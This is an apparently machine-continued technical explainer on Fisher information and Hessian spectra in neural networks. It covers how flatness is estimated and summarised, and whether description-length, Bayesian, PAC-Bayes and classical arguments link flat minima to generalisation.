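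In the two-weight model, raising both weights from 1 to √5 multiplies the squared length of the logit's gradient, a² + b², by five. But p(1 − p) falls by a factor of about thirty, so the top eigenvalue of F falls from 0.393 to 0.066. In a larger classifier, multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1 does not change the most probable class for any input, but a large enough constant shrinks F on every input that is not on a boundary between classes.

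A small F on the training inputs is therefore not evidence that the function is simple. A network that has memorised random labels and one that has learned a simple rule can both have a tiny F if their predictions are confident enough. Comparisons of flatness between classifiers need to account for confidence, for instance by using networks with the same training loss. Regression with a fixed variance doesn't have this problem, because its F contains no factor that vanishes as the fit improves.

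A small error doesn't guarantee a small relative difference between F and H, because F also shrinks as predictions become more confident. If all the labels are 1 and a = b = √5, the error is only 0.007, but the second term of the Hessian still lowers the top eigenvalue by about 10%, from 0.066 to 0.060.

C shrinks even faster than F when the network fits the data confidently. In the same example, its top eigenvalue is 0.00045, less than a hundredth of F's. Shoham and colleagues prove more generally that if a classifier always gives the correct label a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below ½, the ratio of squared error to uncertainty is at most 2ε. On new data, confident mistakes raise the ratio, as in the last row of the table. Shoham and colleagues conclude that one can't reliably estimate the scale of C relative to F from the training data of an overfitted network.

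### Estimating F in large networks

F is too large to store for most networks, so researchers either estimate features of it, such as its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) or its largest eigenvalue, or replace it with a simpler matrix.

The simplest way to estimate the Fisher matrix is to draw one label per input from the model's predictions and average the outer products of the resulting gradients. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation* points out that this takes about as much computation as C and is correct on average. Some implementations use the most likely label instead, which reduces noise but biases the estimate. In the two-weight model at a = b = 1, using the most likely label gives 0.072 for the first diagonal entry, which should be 0.197. In least-squares regression, the most likely output is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero and the estimate is too.

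Sampling is least reliable for confident networks, because most of F then comes from labels that the model rarely produces. At a = b = √5, the probability of drawing a 0 is 0.0067. A sample of 100 labels contains no 0 about half the time, and the estimate is then 148 times too small. Drawing more labels for each input helps, but each extra label repeats most of the backward pass. With a moderate number of classes, computing the Jacobian once and using the exact formula with diag(p) − ppᵀ is more efficient.

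One can estimate the trace of the Fisher matrix F from its products with random vectors, without forming F itself. Let v be a vector whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of vᵀFv is the trace, because the contributions of the off-diagonal entries average to zero. At a = b = 1, the vector (1, 1) gives 0.786 and (1, −1) gives 0, and their average is the correct 0.393. The random error falls with the square root of the number of vectors, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. The error tends to be small relative to the trace when many eigenvalues contribute, and can be large when a few dominate.

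Lanczos iteration estimates the largest eigenvalues of F. It starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by F, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After k steps, it has a k × k matrix whose eigenvalues approximate some of those of F. The largest usually converge first, especially if they are well separated, while the many eigenvalues near zero remain poorly resolved. In exact arithmetic, the estimate of the largest eigenvalue is never too high. On a computer, rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, which can produce spurious copies of eigenvalues already found.

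Random probes and Lanczos iteration are usually run on a subset of the inputs, which adds another source of error. With n inputs and K classes, F has at most n(K − 1) non-zero eigenvalues, so 1,000 inputs and ten classes give no more than 9,000, even in a network with a million weights. Some of the zero eigenvalues may therefore be due to the small sample. The estimate of the largest eigenvalue also tends to be too high, because it partly reflects peculiarities of the chosen inputs.

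A diagonal approximation to the Fisher matrix keeps one number per weight and discards all interactions between weights. At a = b = 1, it replaces the eigenvalues 0.393 and 0 with 0.197 and 0.197, which halves the sharpest curvature and removes the flat direction.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, keeps more of the matrix's structure than the diagonal does. It discards interactions between layers but approximates those within each layer. The gradient for a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's inputs and the gradients with respect to its outputs. KFAC averages the products of the inputs and the products of the gradients separately, as if the two were independent, and combines the resulting matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores two matrices of a million entries each instead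 of one with a trillion. The approximation is inaccurate where a layer's inputs and gradients depend on each other, or where weights in different layers interact strongly. In the two-weight model, a and b belong to different layers, so KFAC does no better than the diagonal.

Shoham and colleagues prove that discarding the interactions between blocks of weights can never lower the soft rank, the trace of F(F + λI)⁻¹. The soft rank roughly counts the eigenvalues of F above the weight-decay strength λ. With λ = 0.1, the two-weight model at a = b = 1 has a soft rank of 0.80, and the diagonal approximation raises it to 1.33. The proof doesn't cover KFAC's assumption of independence within a layer.

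They also tested the approximations on networks small enough to compute F in full, using images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The diagonal approximation clearly overestimated the generalisation gap, and KFAC overestimated it less. The rank correlation between the soft rank and the measured gap was 0.84 with the full matrix, 0.78 with KFAC and 0.68 with the diagonal. The approximations preserved much of the ordering between networks, even though they distorted the values.

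## What do the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix say about flatness?

Each eigenvalue of F is the curvature of the KL divergence along one direction in weight space. There are as many of these directions as weights, so researchers usually compare two networks by reducing each spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) to a single number. There are several ways to do this, and which network counts as flatter can depend on the one they choose.

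### Sharp and flat directions

Let v₁, v₂, … be eigenvectors of F with length 1, at right angles to one another. Any small change to the weights is then a sum of steps along them, δ = Σ cᵢvᵢ, and the divergence becomes

average KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of vᵢ. (λ without a subscript is still the weight-decay strength.) There are no cross terms, so each direction contributes separately. A step along vᵢ alone changes the predictions by a divergence of ε when ½λᵢcᵢ² = ε, which happens at a distance of

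cᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ).

If one eigenvalue is a hundred times as large as another, moving the weights along its eigenvector changes the predictions as much as moving them ten times as far along the smaller one's. To second order, the weights whose predictions differ from the trained network's by less than ε form an ellipsoid around the trained weights, long in the flat directions and short in the sharp ones.

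In the two-weight model at a = b = 1, the eigenvalues are 0.393 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). For ε = 0.01, the formula gives a distance of 0.226 along (1, 1), at which the exact divergence is 0.0110. The formula sets no limit along (1, −1), but the exact divergence reaches 0.01 at a distance of 0.79, about three and a half times as far.

At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the model computes the same function, but the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is 19.7 and its eigenvector points almost entirely along b. The distance for ε = 0.01 falls to 0.032. The eigenvalues therefore depend on the weights as well as on the function the model computes.

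### Why most eigenvalues are zero or small

Many eigenvalues of F are zero because there are more weights than data. For n inputs and K classes, F has at most n(K − 1) non-zero eigenvalues, since each input contributes a matrix JᵀΣJ and Σ has a rank of at most K − 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, which gives a limit of 450,000. In a network with 20 million weights, at least 97.75% of the eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero. This is true whether the network has learned a useful rule, memorised random labels or not been trained at all, so a large number of flat directions is not in itself a sign of good generalisation.

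The same limit lets us compute a spectrum without forming F. For regression with squared error, we can stack the Jacobians for all n inputs into one tall matrix J, with a row for each output on each input. Then F = JᵀJ/n, which has a row for every weight. The matrix JJᵀ/n has the same non-zero eigenvalues but only a row for every output on every input. If JJᵀu = μu with μ ≠ 0, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = μ(Jᵀu), so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) uses a version of this method for classifiers to estimate the Fisher spectrum of a CIFAR-10 network at different stages of training, using 1,500 images and a smaller matrix with 15,000 rows. The estimate is good if the spectrum stops changing as the sample grows.

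JJᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product of two output gradients, which measures how much a training step on one example moves the output on another. As Lou and colleagues note, the kernel and F share their non-zero eigenvalues under squared loss, apart from any factor of 1/n. A small gradient step changes the outputs in proportion to −JJᵀ(f − y), where f − y is the vector of errors. Errors along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue shrink quickly, so the network learns fastest in the sharp directions of weight space. In a softmax classifier, F has Σ between the two Jacobians, so F and the kernel can have quite different spectra.

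The non-zero eigenvalues are usually very unequal too, because gradients for different inputs overlap. Suppose each of 100 gradients is the sum of a shared vector and its own individual vector, where all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The average outer product of the gradients then has one eigenvalue of 1.01 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.01, because the shared vector appears in all 100 terms of the average and each individual vector appears in only one.

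Karakida and colleagues found the same pattern in wide networks with random weights and a fixed number of outputs. As the width M grows, the mean eigenvalue of F shrinks in proportion to 1/M, while the largest grows in proportion to M. The number of weights grows as M², so the trace grows in proportion to M, and the largest eigenvalue remains a fixed share of it. The number of eigenvalues above any fixed threshold grows no faster than M. As in the example above, the largest eigenvalue depends mainly on the overlap between gradients for different inputs. This overlap vanishes in some networks without bias terms, and the theory doesn't cover those networks. The predictions closely matched simulations of networks with three kinds of activation function.

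The theory assumes random weights, so it most directly describes networks before training. A network can therefore be flat in most directions and very sharp in a few before it has learned anything.

### Large eigenvalues and classes

In trained classifiers, the number of large eigenvalues is related to the number of classes. Levent Sagun and colleagues reported in 2016 and 2017 that the Hessian's spectrum had a bulk, mostly near zero, and a few isolated outliers, often as many as there were classes. Their networks had only thousands of weights, but Vardan Papyan found similar patterns in full-sized image classifiers in 2018. In 2019, Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the whole spectrum throughout training.

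Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, traces the outliers to similarities between gradients. For each training example, one can compute the log-loss gradient for the correct label and for every other label the example might have had. F is a weighted average of the outer products of all these gradients. Examples of the same class tend to have similar gradients for the same label, and these shared parts produce large eigenvalues. With K classes, Papyan attributes the spectrum to four sources:

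- The overall mean of the gradients produces the largest eigenvalue.
- Differences between the class means produce the next K − 1.
- Within each class, differences between the mean gradients for different labels produce about K(K − 1) smaller outliers, which may merge into a small bulk of their own.
- Variation between individual examples produces the main bulk.

For CIFAR-10, this gives groups of 1, 9 and 90 eigenvalues outside the main bulk. Papyan tested the attribution by removing each component from the matrix and checking that the matching feature of the spectrum disappeared. Outliers in F also produce outliers in the Hessian H, since F is one of the two terms in H.

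A large eigenvalue may reflect something useful the network has learned, such as a direction that changes the predictions for a whole class at once. Papyan proves that in multinomial logistic regression (a softmax classifier with no hidden layers), the ratio of outliers to bulk in F's spectrum predicts misclassification. This ratio depends on how the curvature is distributed, not on its total amount, so multiplying every eigenvalue by ten leaves it unchanged.

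The eigenvalues in the bulk can span many orders of magnitude, although they look like a single spike at zero on an ordinary histogram. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, report that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow simple power laws, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^−α for some exponent α.

### Spectra of language models

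A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the spectra of the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals F for a softmax model. Their language model had 150 million weights, not counting its input and output tables, and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They averaged over 10 million tokens, so the limit n(K − 1) was far above the number of weights and didn't force any eigenvalue to be zero. They ran the Lanczos method for 1,200 steps and stored every vector to keep them perpendicular, which let them resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest.

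The spectrum often split into a head and a tail, with roughly as many eigenvalues in the head as tokens in the vocabulary, similar to the link with classes in image models. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the network's internal state into logits. The split was clear at batch sizes of 1 and 64 but disappeared at 1,024. Meterez and colleagues attribute the disappearance to the training algorithm, Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running root-mean-square of its past gradients. With large batches, this rescaling can cancel out the head's large eigenvalues. The spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training.

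In the tail, the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.96, so the millionth eigenvalue is about nine times smaller than the hundred-thousandth. But ranks one million to ten million contain ten times as many eigenvalues as ranks 100,000 to one million, so the two ranges contribute almost equally to the trace. There is no natural point at which the remaining directions become negligible. The Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues, and its tail fell more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.65. The largest eigenvalues of the two matrices agreed well.

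Measurements of much larger models are coarser and concern the Hessian. *HessFormer* (2025) estimates the Hessian's spectrum for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) does the same for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion. Both used about ten Lanczos steps, too few to show the shape of the tail. The OpenAI model's Hessian had very large negative eigenvalues on the test text, so it can't be close to F there, because F has no negative eigenvalues.

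The measured spectrum also depends on the step size used to estimate it. Granziol and Juarev estimated Hessian-vector products by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, clear outliers appeared when the step between these settings was a suitable size. When the step was much too small or too large, the outliers no longer stood out and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

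### Summarising a spectrum in one number

The trace, Σ λᵢ, measures the average effect of random changes. Adding independent noise with standard deviation s to every weight causes an average divergence of about ½s² times the trace. The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, measures the worst case, since a step of length r causes a divergence of at most about ½r²λ₁.

The log determinant, Σ log λᵢ, measures the volume of the ellipsoid of weights with nearly unchanged predictions. This volume is proportional to the product of the ellipsoid's half-widths √(2ε/λᵢ), so a lower log determinant means a larger ellipsoid. A single zero eigenvalue makes the log determinant minus infinity, so people commonly add the weight-decay strength λ to every eigenvalue. Subtracting the log determinant for weight decay alone then gives Σ log(1 + λᵢ/λ).

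The stable rank and the soft rank are both approximate counts of sharp directions. Lou and colleagues define the stable rank as Σ λᵢ²/λ₁², which weights each direction by its squared eigenvalue relative to that of the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The soft rank, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ), compares each eigenvalue with the weight decay λ instead. A direction adds almost 1 if λᵢ is much larger than λ, ½ if they are equal, and almost nothing if λᵢ is much smaller.

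Suppose two networks have 100 weights each, and their Fisher matrices both have a trace of 10. One matrix has a single eigenvalue of 10 and 99 zeros, and the other has 100 eigenvalues of 0.1. The table uses λ = 0.01, and lower values in it count as flatter.

| Summary | One eigenvalue of 10 | A hundred of 0.1 | Which is flatter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| Largest eigenvalue | 10 | 0.1 | A hundred of 0.1 |
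| Log determinant, relative to weight decay | 6.9 | 239.8 | One of 10 |
| Stable rank | 1 | 100 | One of 10 |
| Soft rank | 1.0 | 90.9 | One of 10 |

A random step of length 0.1 causes an average divergence of 0.0005 in both networks. The worst step of that length causes a divergence of 0.05 in the network with one sharp direction, but still only 0.0005 in the other. The network with a hundred equal eigenvalues is therefore flatter if we measure the worst-case change to the weights, but sharper if we count the directions the data constrain. Which network is flatter depends on how we summarise the eigenvalues, and theory supports some summaries better than others as predictors of the generalisation gap.

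Another drawback of the largest eigenvalue is that it can reflect the training settings. Meterez and colleagues recount earlier work on gradient descent that uses the whole training set in each step, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian typically rises to about 2/η, with η the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. Two runs can therefore differ in sharpness only because their learning rates differ.

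The stable rank is not strictly a measure of flatness, because it can fall when the network becomes sharper. For example, ten eigenvalues of 1 have a stable rank of 10, but raising one of them to 10 lowers it to 1.09. Shoham and colleagues defend the soft rank as a flatness measure partly because adding curvature in any direction never lowers it. The trace, the largest eigenvalue and the log determinant share this property. The stable rank does have the advantage that it doesn't change when all the eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, so it is less sensitive than the other summaries to the overall shrinkage of F as a classifier becomes more confident.

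"Stable rank" also has two meanings in this literature. *Fisher Width* (2026) divides the trace by the largest eigenvalue, which gives the stable rank of the square root of F, and calls the result the effective Fisher dimension. Both versions give 1 and 100 for the networks in the table, but they differ for spectra with long tails. For a million eigenvalues of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, a tail similar to the one Meterez and colleagues measured, the version that squares the eigenvalues gives 1.6 and the other gives 14.4.

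With a long tail, the soft rank can also be much larger than the number of eigenvalues above λ, which is how it is usually read. With λ = 0.001, about a thousand of these million eigenvalues are above λ, but the soft rank is about 6,900. Most of it comes from directions with eigenvalues below λ, which each add a small fraction. The soft rank also depends heavily on λ. As λ approaches zero, it approaches the ordinary rank of F, and when λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, it is close to the trace divided by λ.

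In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that this choice matters in a real language model. They measured the Fisher spectrum of each of the 144 components of Pythia-1B (its attention heads and the larger blocks between them) at 154 points in training, on a bracket-matching task. They compared the spectra with each component's causal effect, meaning how much the predictions changed when they removed its output. Changes in the trace tracked changes in causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, but largely because both followed a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, equal to half a soft rank, was more specific to individual components, but it did not track the growing effect of a component that had already taken on its role in the task. Such a component's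 effect can grow because its existing directions become sharper, which raises the trace but barely changes the count.

### Stable rank and test accuracy

Lou and colleagues used the stable rank of F to compare three networks that generalised to different degrees. All three were VGG19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The first had a learning rate of 0.02 and reached a test accuracy of 90.59%. The second had a learning rate of 0.001 and reached 83.07%. The third also had a learning rate of 0.001, but 20% of its training labels were random, and it reached 70.41%.

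Lou and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix F separately for each layer and found that a lower stable rank went with higher test accuracy. The stable rank of F was small in every layer and lower than that of the corresponding tangent kernel. They interpret a low stable rank as a sign of robustness, because few directions in weight space can then change the predictions much.

They also tested whether the sharp directions were the useful ones. They measured how closely the eigenvectors of each layer's tangent kernel with large eigenvalues aligned with the vector of correct labels. The alignment was close to 1 in the middle layers of the best network and small in the other two networks. When they repeated the measurement with F, the values were too small to support any conclusion, and they left the reason for future work. This is possibly because F gives little weight to examples on which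 the network is confident. Its leading eigenvectors may then depend mostly on a few uncertain examples, while the label vector weights the whole training set equally.

Three networks are very weak evidence that stable rank is related to accuracy. There are only six ways to order them, so a measure unrelated to accuracy would produce the predicted order one time in six. The many layers don't add independent evidence, because they belong to the same three networks. The networks also differed in learning rate and label noise, and either could affect the spectrum and the accuracy separately. For instance, random labels make the gradients within a class less alike. On Papyan's account, this should weaken the outliers and could raise the stable rank even if the network were no sharper overall.

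Measuring each layer separately also leaves out the interactions between layers, which can be large. Granziol and Juarev found that ignoring these interactions in the Hessian of a language model with 0.6 billion weights produced an average relative error of 94% in the Hessian's products with random vectors. A stronger test would need many networks trained with the same labels to the same training loss, several random starts for each setting, and a summary statistic that rises whenever the network becomes sharper.

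## Why would flat solutions generalise better?

Different summaries of the spectrum can rank two networks in opposite orders, so a theory that links flatness to generalisation needs to single out one summary. Researchers have offered four main arguments. Those from description length and Bayesian statistics lead to the log determinant, and PAC-Bayes bounds usually lead to the trace. Classical estimation theory leads to a count of directions, which may not depend on the amount of curvature.

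### Description length

According to the principle of minimum description length, the best model is the one that minimises the combined length of the descriptions of the model and its misfit to the data. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), where the model's description length is the number of bits needed to describe the weights. For a network that outputs probabilities, the description length of the misfit is the total log loss, because an ideal code gives an outcome of probability p a codeword of length −log p.

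A finite description has to round the weights. Suppose we round them to a grid with spacing Δᵢ along the i-th eigenvector of H. The mean squared rounding error is Δᵢ²/12, so rounding raises the total log loss on n training examples by about nλᵢΔᵢ²/24. Stating the position on the grid costs −log Δᵢ plus a constant. The sum of the two costs is smallest at

Δᵢ = √(12/(nλᵢ)),

where it equals ½ log(nλᵢ) plus a constant. Adding up all d directions gives

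description length = n × loss + ½ Σ log λᵢ + (d/2) log n + constants.

If two solutions of the same network have the same training loss, the one with the lower log determinant has the shorter description. A direction a hundred times flatter allows a grid ten times as coarse, which saves one decimal digit, or 3.3 bits.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used a simpler version in 1994. They took a box of acceptable weights with sides parallel to the weight axes, and measured the description length of each weight as minus the logarithm of the corresponding side length. Jia and Su (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization*, object that such a box can greatly underestimate the flatness of a network with many weights. In the two-weight model at a = b = 1, for example, the flat direction is diagonal. For a divergence of 0.01, the box can extend only 0.16 along each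 axis, although the weights can move 0.79 along the diagonal.

A counting argument connects short descriptions to new data. Take a code that someone fixed before seeing the data, and let L be the length of a description in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the training data well by chance. More precisely, the sum of e^−L over all descriptions is at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a given setting's error rate on new data exceeds its training error rate by t or more to e^(−2nt²). Allowing each setting a failure probability of δe^−L gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

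error on new data ≤ training error + √((L + log(1/δ)) / (2n))

for all settings at once. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a description of 1,000 bits guarantees a gap in error rate of at most 0.187, and one of 2,000 bits a gap of at most 0.264. A million weights at one bit each give a bound of 5.9, which is useless for an error rate. The argument therefore works for large networks only if most directions cost almost nothing.

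*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) showed that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits needed to encode the parameters are counted. Such networks therefore have short descriptions, but this result doesn't establish that low precision in the weights makes the descriptions short.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber justify preferring flat minima by comparing two distributions over weights, one learned from the training sample and one learned from the complete relation between inputs and outputs. They define overfitting as the KL divergence between the two. Their argument assumes that every minimum of the training error lies close to a peak of the distribution for the complete relation, and that these peaks are not sharp. The second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, since looking for flat regions is clearly sensible if the good regions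 are flat. Their journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), presents the argument as both Bayesian and based on description length, and lists as an advantage that the method doesn't depend on a good prior. But measuring the precision of every weight in the same units is a kind of prior, since it treats equally large boxes as equally plausible.

Jia and Su use log det H at a minimum of the training loss directly as their measure, and call H there the observed Fisher information. They assume training with label smoothing, which gives the incorrect classes a small target probability, so that a network can fit its targets exactly with finite weights. When it does, H equals F.

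They relate the measure to a criterion that Jorma Rissanen derived in 1996, which adds (d/2) log(n/2π) and log ∫√(det F(θ)) dθ to the total log loss. The integral measures how many distinguishable distributions the model contains. Over a small region of fixed volume V around a minimum, its logarithm is about log V + ½ log det F, which agrees with the rounding calculation above. Jia and Su report that the measure was a strong indicator of which minima generalised well. The measure requires isolated minima, because a single flat direction makes the determinant zero. When there are fewer examples than weights, they have to estimate the measure from the non-zero eigenvalues.

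### Bayesian evidence

A Bayesian compares models by their evidence, the probability of the data averaged over the prior distribution of the weights:

p(data) = ∫ p(data|θ) p(θ) dθ.

Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior. A penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² on the average loss is a penalty of ½nλ‖θ‖² on the total, which is minus the log density of a Gaussian with variance 1/(nλ), up to a constant. Laplace's approximation expands the logarithm of the integrand to second order around its maximum θ̂. The integral is then Gaussian, and the result is

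−log p(data) ≈ n × loss(θ̂) + ½nλ‖θ̂‖² + ½ Σ log(1 + λᵢ/λ).

The last term, half the log determinant relative to weight decay, measures how much the data narrow the range of plausible weights. The prior has a standard deviation of 1/√(nλ) in every direction, and the data reduce it to 1/√(n(λᵢ + λ)) along eigenvector i. A sharp minimum occupies a smaller fraction of the prior's range, so the prior gives it less probability. Directions with λᵢ far below λ add almost nothing to the term, because the data hardly narrow the range of weights along them.

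The two networks in the earlier example both have 100 weights and a trace of 10, but one has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10 and the other has a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the last term is 3.5 nats for the first network and 119.9 nats for the second. If the other terms are equal, the difference of 116 nats comes to 0.0116 nats per example with 10,000 examples. The total difference depends heavily on the choice of prior, and falls to 3.6 nats with λ = 1.

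By the chain rule of probability, the negative log evidence is the total log loss from predicting each training example from the earlier ones, averaging over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability given those earlier examples. It is also the length of a code for the data, so this argument and the one from description length reach the same summary. But the total includes early predictions made with very little data. A model can have lower evidence than another because it does badly on those predictions, yet have lower loss on new data after all n examples. The evidence also measures the quality of predictions averaged over a whole region of weights, whereas practitioners normally use a single trained network.

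David MacKay used this approach in 1992 to compare minima found with different strengths of weight decay. Comparing minima of the same network this way treats the region around each as a separate model. The argument depends on the prior and on the Gaussian approximation, which can be poor when the loss stays level over long distances in some directions. The approximation also needs positive curvature, which is one reason to use F in place of H.

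### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is "probably approximately correct") apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. The bounds allow a larger gap between training and test error the more Q differs from a prior distribution P. The prior must be chosen before seeing the training data, but it doesn't have to be right.

A common choice centres P on some starting weights θ₀ and Q on the trained weights θ̂, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² on every weight in both. The KL divergence between Q and P, which here are distributions over weights and not over outputs, is then ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²). For a loss between 0 and 1, the version in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022) is

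E_Q[loss on new data] ≤ E_Q[training loss] + √( (‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ.

Flatness enters through the training loss of the noisy network. If δ now stands for the noise in the weights, the gradient term gᵀδ averages to zero and the average of δδᵀ is σ²I. Hence

E_Q[training loss] ≈ loss(θ̂) + ½σ² tr(H).

More noise makes Q and P harder to tell apart but raises the training loss. A flat solution tolerates more noise, so it has a better bound.

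The trade-off is easiest to see in versions of the bound that divide the KL divergence by n instead of taking a square root. Let D be the distance ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖ and T the trace. Ignoring constants, the penalty is ½σ²T + D²/(2σ²n). It is smallest at σ² = D/√(nT), where it equals D√(T/n). For example, if D = 5, T = 100 and n = 50,000, the penalty is 0.22. A network with the same D and a quarter of the trace would have half the penalty. Because the penalty also grows with D, a flat solution far from the starting weights can have a worse bound than a sharp one nearby.

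Since σ also determines the prior, one can't choose the best value after training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) therefore proves the bound for a list of prior variances and divides the permitted failure probability among them. This loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm.

Bounds of this kind can be informative when D is small. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) proves a bound for a fine-tuned network that depends on the trace of the Hessian. When computed from measured traces, the bound matched the scale of the observed generalisation gaps. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) instead derives 1/σ² as a measure of sharpness, where σ is the scale of the noise the network tolerates. If σ is set so that the noise raises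 the average loss by 0.1, then 1/σ² is about 5 tr(H), so the two measures are proportional wherever the second-order approximation holds.

Both sides of the bound refer to the noisy network. The bound applies to the trained network only if adding the noise doesn't lower the loss on new data, a condition that *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* states explicitly. According to the paper, this should hold in practice for final solutions, but not necessarily for all weights. A sharp solution may generalise well even if its noisy copies do badly on both training and new data. In that case the bound is loose, so it can't show that sharp solutions generalise badly.

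A PAC-Bayes bound can also use the worst-case effect of the noise instead of the average. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a length of about σ√d, and the worst step of that length raises the loss by about ½σ²dλ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. This is at least as large as the average increase, ½σ² tr(H), so the bound is still valid, but it can be much looser. For the network with one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 zeros, the worst-case increase is 100 times the average. PAC-Bayes therefore supports the largest eigenvalue less strongly than the trace as a measure of flatness.

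The trace itself appears only because the noise is the same in every direction. Suppose instead that the prior has variance 1/(nλ) in every direction and that we choose the noise variance sᵢ² separately for each eigenvector. The rise in the total training loss plus the KL divergence is smallest when

sᵢ² = 1/(n(λᵢ + λ)),

and its minimum is

½nλD² + ½ Σ log(1 + λᵢ/λ).

If the prior is centred at zero, these are exactly the last two terms of the Bayesian formula, so PAC-Bayes with the best Gaussian noise also leads to the log determinant. The trace is a good substitute only when every λᵢ is well below λ, because log(1 + x) is then close to x. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) also obtains the trace from equal noise, but raises objections to it as a measure of sharpness.

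Other choices remove flatness from the bound altogether. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, assume that the covariances of P and Q are proportional, so that only the distance between their centres varies. They approximate the prior covariance by F⁻¹/n, and the penalty becomes proportional to n(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ̂ − θ₀). For small changes, this is 2n times the KL divergence between the predictions at θ̂ and θ₀. It measures how far the predictions have moved, and a sharp solution can score well if they have moved little. (The algorithm computes the matrix from training-loss gradients, so in practice it resembles C more than F.)

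Jia and Su also give a PAC-Bayes bound for the log determinant. But their prior is uniform over a neighbourhood of the trained minimum, whose location and shape depend on the training data. The standard theorem requires a prior that doesn't depend on those data, so their proof doesn't account for the use of the data to find the neighbourhood.

### The classical estimate of the gap

Classical statistics estimates the expected size of the gap, rather than an upper limit on it. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest average loss over the population, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the loss on n training examples. Here H and C are population averages evaluated at θ*.

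At θ*, the gradients of individual examples average to zero over the population, but their average ĝ over the training set is generally not zero. Its covariance is C/n. Since the training gradient does vanish at θ̂, a first-order expansion gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ĝ,

and so the covariance of the shift is H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n.

On new data, the loss at θ̂ is higher than at θ* by about ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*), which averages tr(CH⁻¹)/(2n). On the training data, the loss at θ̂ is lower than at θ* by the same average amount, because θ̂ has adapted to the sample. At θ* itself, the two losses are equal on average. Adding the two halves gives

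expected gap ≈ tr(CH⁻¹)/n.

Kei Takeuchi published this result in 1976. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the same two halves.

When C = H, as it does for a correct model, CH⁻¹ is the identity matrix and the expected gap is d/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. This is the correction in Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion, and it doesn't depend on the size of the curvature. If H and C for a single weight are both multiplied by 100, any given error in the weight raises the loss a hundred times as much, but the data also determine the weight ten times as precisely. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, the two effects cancel, and a sharp direction and a flat one each add 1/n to the gap.

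When C and H differ, curvature alone doesn't determine the generalisation gap either. In the example of a Gaussian with variance 1 fitted to data with variance 9, H is 1 and C is 9. The gap is 9/n, compared with 1/n for data with variance 1, although the curvature is the same in both cases. Thomas and colleagues raise this as a general objection to measures based only on flatness. The gap arises because the training data differ from the population. Curvature determines how much a given difference adds to the gap, but contains no information about how large the difference is.

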